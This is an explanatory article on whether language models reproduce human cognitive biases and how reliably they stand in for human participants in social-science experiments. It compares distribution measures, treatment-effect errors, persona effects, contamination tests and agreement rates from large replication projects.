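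Experiments by Mukherjee and Chang fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. GPT-4 Turbo never made the conjunction error when they changed only Linda's name. They then gave it a paragraph about a hobby and asked whether its author was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and enjoy the hobby. It chose the combination in 73 percent of trials, and in 96 percent when they asked who had written the paragraph. GPT-4 Turbo had probably learned the answer to the Linda problem without applying the rule elsewhere. But its errors on the new versions could come from prediction or from human text that contains the same error.

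### Trading accuracy against effort

Some psychologists explain human biases as a sensible use of limited mental resources. On this view, called resource rationality, people choose the method of thinking with the highest value of

benefit of accuracy − cost of effort

Anchoring could arise because people start from the number they have just heard and stop adjusting it when further thought no longer seems worthwhile.

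Mukherjee and Chang propose that language models make a similar trade-off. They distinguish "instrumental" shortcuts, which a model uses when exact calculation is too demanding, from "mimetic" ones, which it copies from people and uses whether or not they save effort. They interpret the conjunction errors as mimetic but find instrumental shortcuts in the beauty contest.

In one version of the contest, the guess closest to 0.9 times the average won. The models were told to rule out impossible guesses for a stated number of rounds, and that the other players were copies of themselves with the same instructions. After n rounds, the highest possible guess is 100 × 0.9ⁿ, or 31.4 after 11 rounds and 6.5 after 26. For 11 rounds, GPT-4 Turbo guessed 26.8 on average and GPT-4 only 8.6. For 26 rounds, more than 55 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's guesses were 0.1 or lower.

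Mukherjee and Chang attribute GPT-4's lower guesses to its context window, which holds 8,192 tokens compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000. But a context window limits how much text a model can take into account, not how much it calculates for each token, and a full solution would have fitted into either window.

When Mukherjee and Chang told the models that they could write more than 3,000 words, GPT-4's average guess rose for all six numbers of rounds tested with the fraction 0.9. For 11 rounds, it rose from 8.6 to 27.2, close to GPT-4 Turbo's average. Mukherjee and Chang see no pattern in the results, but the consistent increase may mean that GPT-4 could already do the calculation and tended to cut it short.

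The models may have copied their guesses near 0 from written sources rather than developing a shortcut themselves. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised 0 from explanations of the beauty contest.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, at least over the short range tested, which is also hard to reconcile with limited effort as the cause. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, longer reasoning moved the scores slightly further from the human direction. So far, the evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and effort is weaker than the evidence for effects of pretraining and tuning.

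The reversed framing effect in that study is hard to explain by any kind of copying, since a model that imitated people should err in the same direction as people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* suggests that training models to prefer "rational" answers may have overcorrected for the usual framing effect. Running the same vignettes on every published training stage of an open model such as Olmo would show whether the reversal appears during tuning.

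## What it takes to compare a model with people

Any explanation of where a model's human-like biases come from assumes that its answers resemble people's. Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same answers, or get quite different answers from the same model, depending on how they set up the comparison.

### Averages and whole distributions

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has $100 to divide. A selfish rational agent offers $1, people offer $40 on average, and a model always offers $50. The model's offer is $10 from the human average and $49 from the rational offer, so by Azaria's standard the model is more like people than like a rational agent. But a program that offered a random multiple of $10, from $0 to $100, would also average $50 and get the same score.

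Comparing whole distributions separates the two. Suppose half of people offer $50, 30 percent offer $40, 10 percent offer $20 and 10 percent offer $10, which gives the average of $40:

| Player | Average offer | Standard deviation | Total variation distance from people | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $40 | $13 | 0 | $0 |
| Model | $50 | $0 | 0.50 | $10 |
| Random program | $50 | $32 | 0.64 | $18 |
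| Selfish agent | $1 | $0 | 1.00 | $39 |

The model's total variation distance is 0.50 because only half of people make the same offer as the model. Its Wasserstein distance is $10 because 30 percent of the offers would have to move by $10, 10 percent by $30 and 10 percent by $40 (3 + 3 + 4 = 10).

Neither measure is enough alone. A model that always offered $51 would have a total variation distance of 1.00, as bad as the selfish agent's, because nobody in this sample offers exactly $51. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Gao and colleagues used, has the same problem. The Wasserstein distance works well here, giving $11, but it can hide a lack of variety. A model that varied its offers just as people do, but made each one $10 too high, would have a distance of $10, the same as the model that always offers $50. Researchers therefore need to report the spread of offers as well.

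Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found little variety in GPT-4o's answers. It gave exactly $50 in all 100 runs of the dictator game. Averaged over five decisions, the standard deviation of its answers was 5.4 percent of the available range, compared with 23.1 percent for people. It still passed Mei and colleagues' Turing-style test in every game. Llama 3.1 8B varied almost as much as people, at 21.8 percent, but failed the test in two games. Each model ran at its default temperature, which ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1 for GPT-4o, so the spreads are hard to compare between models.

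### Similar answers, wrong effects

Many experiments measure how much an intervention changes people's answers. A simulation can predict those answers fairly closely and still get the change wrong. Suppose people's support for a policy averages 50 points without a persuasive message and 55 with it. A simulation that gives 60 and 65 is 10 points off both times but gets the 5-point effect right. One that gives 50 and 65 is off by only 5 points on average, but its effect is 15 points, three times too large.

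Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this problem in a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, simulated each participant from a profile. Li and Ji compared them with two ordinary regression models fitted to human answers:

| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in treatment effects |
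|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Regression models | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large. The prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no intervention made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Across countries, errors in predicting answers and errors in estimating effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10.

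The simulated people acted on their beliefs too consistently, which was part of the problem. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and climate action was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt.

### One participant, many calls

A thousand calls to a model with the same prompt may look like a survey of a thousand people, but they all come from one answer distribution, like repeated answers from a single person. In a human sample,

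total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's average answers

Repeated calls can only estimate the first part. More calls measure the model's own distribution more precisely, but they don't add people.

The missing variance can inflate Cohen's d, as with GPT-4o's ratings of Putin. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated 14 psychology experiments on text-davinci-003, the GPT-3 version that Shaki and colleagues also tested. In one experiment, people consider an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat, although the coat costs more. Cohen's d for this effect was 0.78 for people in Many Labs 2, a large replication project, and 9.25 for the model, whose answers varied much less.

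Persona prompts, which describe a different person in each call, can add some of the missing variance between people. In Wang and colleagues' games, adding a persona significantly changed a model's choices in 35.7 percent of comparisons, and occupation had more influence than age, sex, education or ethnicity.

The variety that personas add to a model's answers may not resemble human variety. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a male and a female persona shifted a model's answers in the same direction. They also point out that when training text mentions a person's identity, someone else usually wrote it. A persona may therefore reflect how outsiders describe a group rather than how its members answer.

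Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested personas on a larger scale in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, using ten models and 45 hypotheses from published human studies. They scored how far the simulated and human experiments supported the same conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling a model to act as a human participant raised the score noticeably for 15 hypotheses and lowered it for another 15. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, and also adding a life story made almost no difference to it.

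Testing several wordings of a question can show that a result doesn't depend on one phrase, but it doesn't replace sampling different people. Pooling different models also adds some variety. In Liu and colleagues' study, a mixture of all ten models' answers agreed with the human results at least as well as most of the individual models did.

A model's lack of memory between calls can be an advantage. Horton and colleagues gave simulated people four versions of a decision about a road-safety budget. Each version presented a different division of the money as the current one. The same 24 simulated people could answer all four, whereas real participants would probably have noticed what was changing.

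### When nearly every answer is the same

Park and colleagues ran each experiment about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, so they expected varied answers. In six of the 14 experiments, at least 99 percent of the answers to a key question were identical or nearly so, which made the planned analysis impossible. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model seemed to answer questions of taste, politics or morality as if there were one right answer.

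| Answer | People in Many Labs 2 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 | 51% | 100% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people is permissible | 17% | 0% |
| Would let a supermarket use footage of them in a commercial | 54% | Over 99% |
| Would travel to another shop for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% |
| Would travel for the same saving on an expensive item | 32% | 100% |

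The last two rows test a bias that Kahneman and Tversky described. The saving is the same in both cases, but people are more willing to travel for it when the original price is low. By the rational benchmark, the model did better than people because it made the same choice both times. But a program that always chose to travel would get the same result without comparing any prices. A better test of the bias would reduce the discount until the model refused to travel, then compare the two versions near that point.

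Personas did not vary the model's answers to the trolley question. Park and colleagues gave the model random combinations of characteristics, such as a 50-year-old Black Christian woman with an advanced degree, and it still called pushing the man wrong in all 982 answers.

The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight experiments that could be analysed, and the people in Many Labs 2 did so in only four. If the model had been compared only with the original studies, it would have been faulted for not reproducing findings that people don't reproduce either.

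Newer models can also give the same answer in both conditions. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 study, people switched from the certain option to the gamble when the wording changed from gains to losses, but the models often preferred the certain option under both wordings.

### Has the model seen the experiment before?

Contamination means that a model's training text contained the experiment or its results. The model can then look human because it repeats what people chose, or rational because it repeats the textbook solution.

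One test is to reword the experiment, as Horton and colleagues did with their question about the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated it into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten variations, including one about a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. They also asked GPT-4 for ten "adversarial" versions that should make people answer differently.

In all these versions, simulated people with more right-wing views generally considered the price rises fairer, as in the original. Some details changed in the translations, where simulated liberals considered the rises fairer than moderates did. The original result therefore doesn't depend on one familiar passage. But every version still asks about a shop that raises its price when demand is high, and a model could have learned from many other texts how socialists and libertarians feel about that. A stricter test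 is to change the rules so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as Zhang and Sarkar did with the 11–20 game.

Another approach is to test models on a recent finding that contradicts older research. The economist Ryan Oprea found that people misjudge the value of lotteries in a well-known pattern, and that they misjudge payments that are certain but complicated to work out in the same way. When Horton and colleagues tested five models, the pattern appeared either with both risky and certain payments or with neither. Three stronger models mostly gave the correct value, but showed the human pattern when the prompt described them as very bad at maths. Horton and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely, partly because Oprea's paper became widely known only in 2024 and they had changed its probabilities and payoffs.

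The best way to guard against a model recalling published results is to use experiments whose results were not yet public when its training text was collected. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. For unpublished experiments the correlation was 0.90, according to *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). If the model had relied on remembered results, it should have done worse on these. It could still have drawn on older studies of similar questions, as human experts do when they make forecasts.

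### Order, format and version

A model's answer can depend on the order of the options. Park and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 to place itself on a scale from liberal to conservative, and 99.6 percent of its answers were "strongly conservative". When they reversed the scale, 99.3 percent were "strongly liberal", so the model had nearly always picked the last option. Even when it called itself liberal, the model rated moral concerns more like human conservatives than like human liberals, so its self-placement was a poor guide to its other answers. But six of the nine uniform answers they tested held when the order was reversed.

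Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the format on four models. In one experiment, each model divided 100 points between two accounts 25 times. The accounts had different exchange rates, and only one, chosen at random, would pay out. The researchers scored the choices with an index that equals 1 if all 25 fit one stable set of preferences and falls as the choices contradict each other more seriously. In earlier experiments with similar tasks, people's average scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980.

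| Model | One decision at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |

Qwen was as consistent as the most consistent human sample when it made one decision at a time, but much less consistent than any human sample when it answered all the questions at once. A researcher could therefore report that Qwen is either more rational or less rational than most people, depending on the format.

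When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of amount in the economic games with 21 fixed options, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision. These changes appeared in all four models, including the two larger ones.

Adding a single fact to the prompt can also change the result. Horton and colleagues had 43 models choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. Introducing a minimum wage led the models to hire people with about one month more experience on average. When the prompt also mentioned the typical wage for the job, the increase was about three months.

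Results also depend on the model. In the road-safety experiment, describing a division of the budget as the current one multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5 in GPT-4, but only by about 1.4 in GPT-4o. Companies withdraw old models, which can make it impossible to repeat a study exactly. Liu and colleagues had to finish one part of their study with Grok 4.3 because Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available.

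Wang and colleagues recommend staying close to the procedure used with people. They advise asking one question at a time, letting the model answer freely where possible, and reporting how many answers were invalid. They also advise against personas unless the research question requires them, since a model without one can stand for a typical member of the public. Leaving out personas makes studies easier to compare, but it gives the researcher only one participant.

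Following the human procedure can be difficult because published papers often leave out details. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, 12 social scientists each used the authors' software to reconstruct an experiment they knew well. The software flagged 98 points where something was missing, unclear or contradictory, with between 4 and 15 per experiment. One paper described a different rating scale from the one used in its experiment. Studies of laboratory effects also have to replace physical features with text. Shaki and colleagues, for example, used capitals in place of large print.

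### Agreement rates in large replications

Several projects have repeated dozens or hundreds of human experiments on language models. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 findings about the effects of media. Cui and colleagues (2025) replicated psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises their results. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu had models predict the outcomes of economists' experiments in real-world settings. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine laboratory experiments on business decisions with 11 models.

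| Project | Material | Agreement with the human results |
|---|---|---|
| *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* | 133 media findings | 76% of main effects, 27% of interactions |
| Cui and colleagues | Dozens of psychology and management experiments | 73–81% of main effects, 46–63% of interactions |
| Chen and colleagues | 276 field experiments | 78% |
| *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* | 9 business experiments | From 3 of 9 (Qwen2.5 7B) to 7 of 9 (Qwen2.5 72B) |
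| Liu and colleagues | 12 classic studies | 50% of comparisons in the human direction |

An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect of another, for example when a message persuades women but not men. Models reproduce interactions less reliably than main effects. So do repeat studies with people, partly because detecting an interaction requires more participants. Chen and colleagues' models also predicted the results of field experiments less accurately when the experiments were about ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

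A rate of 75 or 80 percent is less impressive than it looks because most published experiments confirm the researchers' hypothesis, so a program that always predicted success would also score well. In Cui and colleagues' results, GPT-4 often produced significant effects where the original study had found none, which suggests that this concern is real. Such effects are more likely in large simulated samples with little variation, where even a tiny difference between two conditions becomes significant.

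Liu and colleagues' study, a benchmark called HumanStudy-Bench, used two scores to separate the existence of an effect from its size. For the first, let h be the probability that the effect is real given the human data, and a the same probability given the model's answers. In the simplest version,

agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

If the human data and the model's answers both give a probability of 0.95, the agreement is 0.905. If the model's answers give 0.05 instead, the agreement is 0.095. The full version of the score also distinguishes positive from negative effects. Average scores ranged from 0.359 to 0.589, depending on the model and the persona.

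The second score compares effect sizes:

size agreement = 1 − (mean squared difference between the effects) / (the difference expected if they were unrelated)

Suppose the human effects in three experiments are 1, 2 and 3, and the model's are 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the size agreement is only 0.36, because each of the model's effects is twice the human one. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), notes that a model could exaggerate an effect tenfold and still have a high correlation.

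In Liu and colleagues' study, the best agreement between simulated and human effect sizes was 0.292. Even among simulated effects in the right direction, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the human size. For example, students tend to think their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they themselves are. This gap was 1.71 points in the human study, but the median simulated gap was 0.63 points.

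The difference between correlation and effect size also helps reconcile these results with the correlation of 0.85 in Hewitt and colleagues' study, whose predictions ranked the effects well but systematically overestimated them. The experiments differed too, since Hewitt and colleagues simulated surveys of the American public, while HumanStudy-Bench includes economic games, on which many of the models did poorly. On 15 "megastudies", which each test many interventions at once, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

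The 12 studies in HumanStudy-Bench date from 1946 to 2003 and include some of the best-known experiments in psychology, so contamination should have helped the models, but they still missed or reversed half of the effects. Evidently, having the results in the training text is not enough to make a model answer as the participants did. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger ones might do better.

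*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* presents software for running many more comparisons between models and people. Four research teams have already used it to convert more than a hundred papers into programs. The paper doesn't report how often its simulations agree with human results.

### Stand-ins for human subjects

Horton and colleagues defend simulations by comparing them to economic theory. Economists learn from models of perfectly rational people, although no one is perfectly rational. A simulated experiment can likewise suggest what to test. To be useful, it only has to improve on the researcher's own guesses, and even trained social scientists forecast experiments poorly. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters, though it did poorly on field experiments and on differences between demographic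 groups.

Horton and colleagues also argue that memorisation isn't always a flaw. A student who has memorised the definition of an equilibrium can solve new games, while one who has memorised only the solution to the prisoner's dilemma will fail when the payoffs change. Similarly, a model that has learned general findings about people might be able to apply them to new situations.

Critics object most to using simulations in place of human data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports pointed methodological criticism of the Centaur developers' claim to predict behaviour "in any experiment expressible in language". Li and Ji's results raise a practical problem for simulating experiments that nobody has run, which is where simulation is most attractive. Without human results for comparison, researchers can check only whether the answers look realistic,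 and that is little evidence that the effects are right.

Training on human data can narrow the gap between a model's answers and people's. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. Its predictions for entirely new studies came 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers.

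Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider replacing people unreliable and propose combining predictions with human answers instead. In the simplest version of this approach, the model predicts an answer for everyone in a large group, and the researcher surveys a random part of the group to correct the predictions:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those surveyed

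Suppose a model predicts an average of 60 for 5,000 people. In a survey of 200 of them chosen at random, the average prediction is 61 and the average real answer is 51. The correction is −10, so the estimate for all 5,000 is 50. If the model is wrong by the same amount for everyone, this correction removes the error.

The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts differences between people. If real answers have a standard deviation of 25 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 15, the survey of 200 people is nearly as precise as an ordinary survey of 200 × (25/15)², or about 556 people. But if the model predicts the same answer for everyone, as text-davinci-003 did on the trolley question, the errors vary as much as the answers do, so the predictions don't make the survey more precise.
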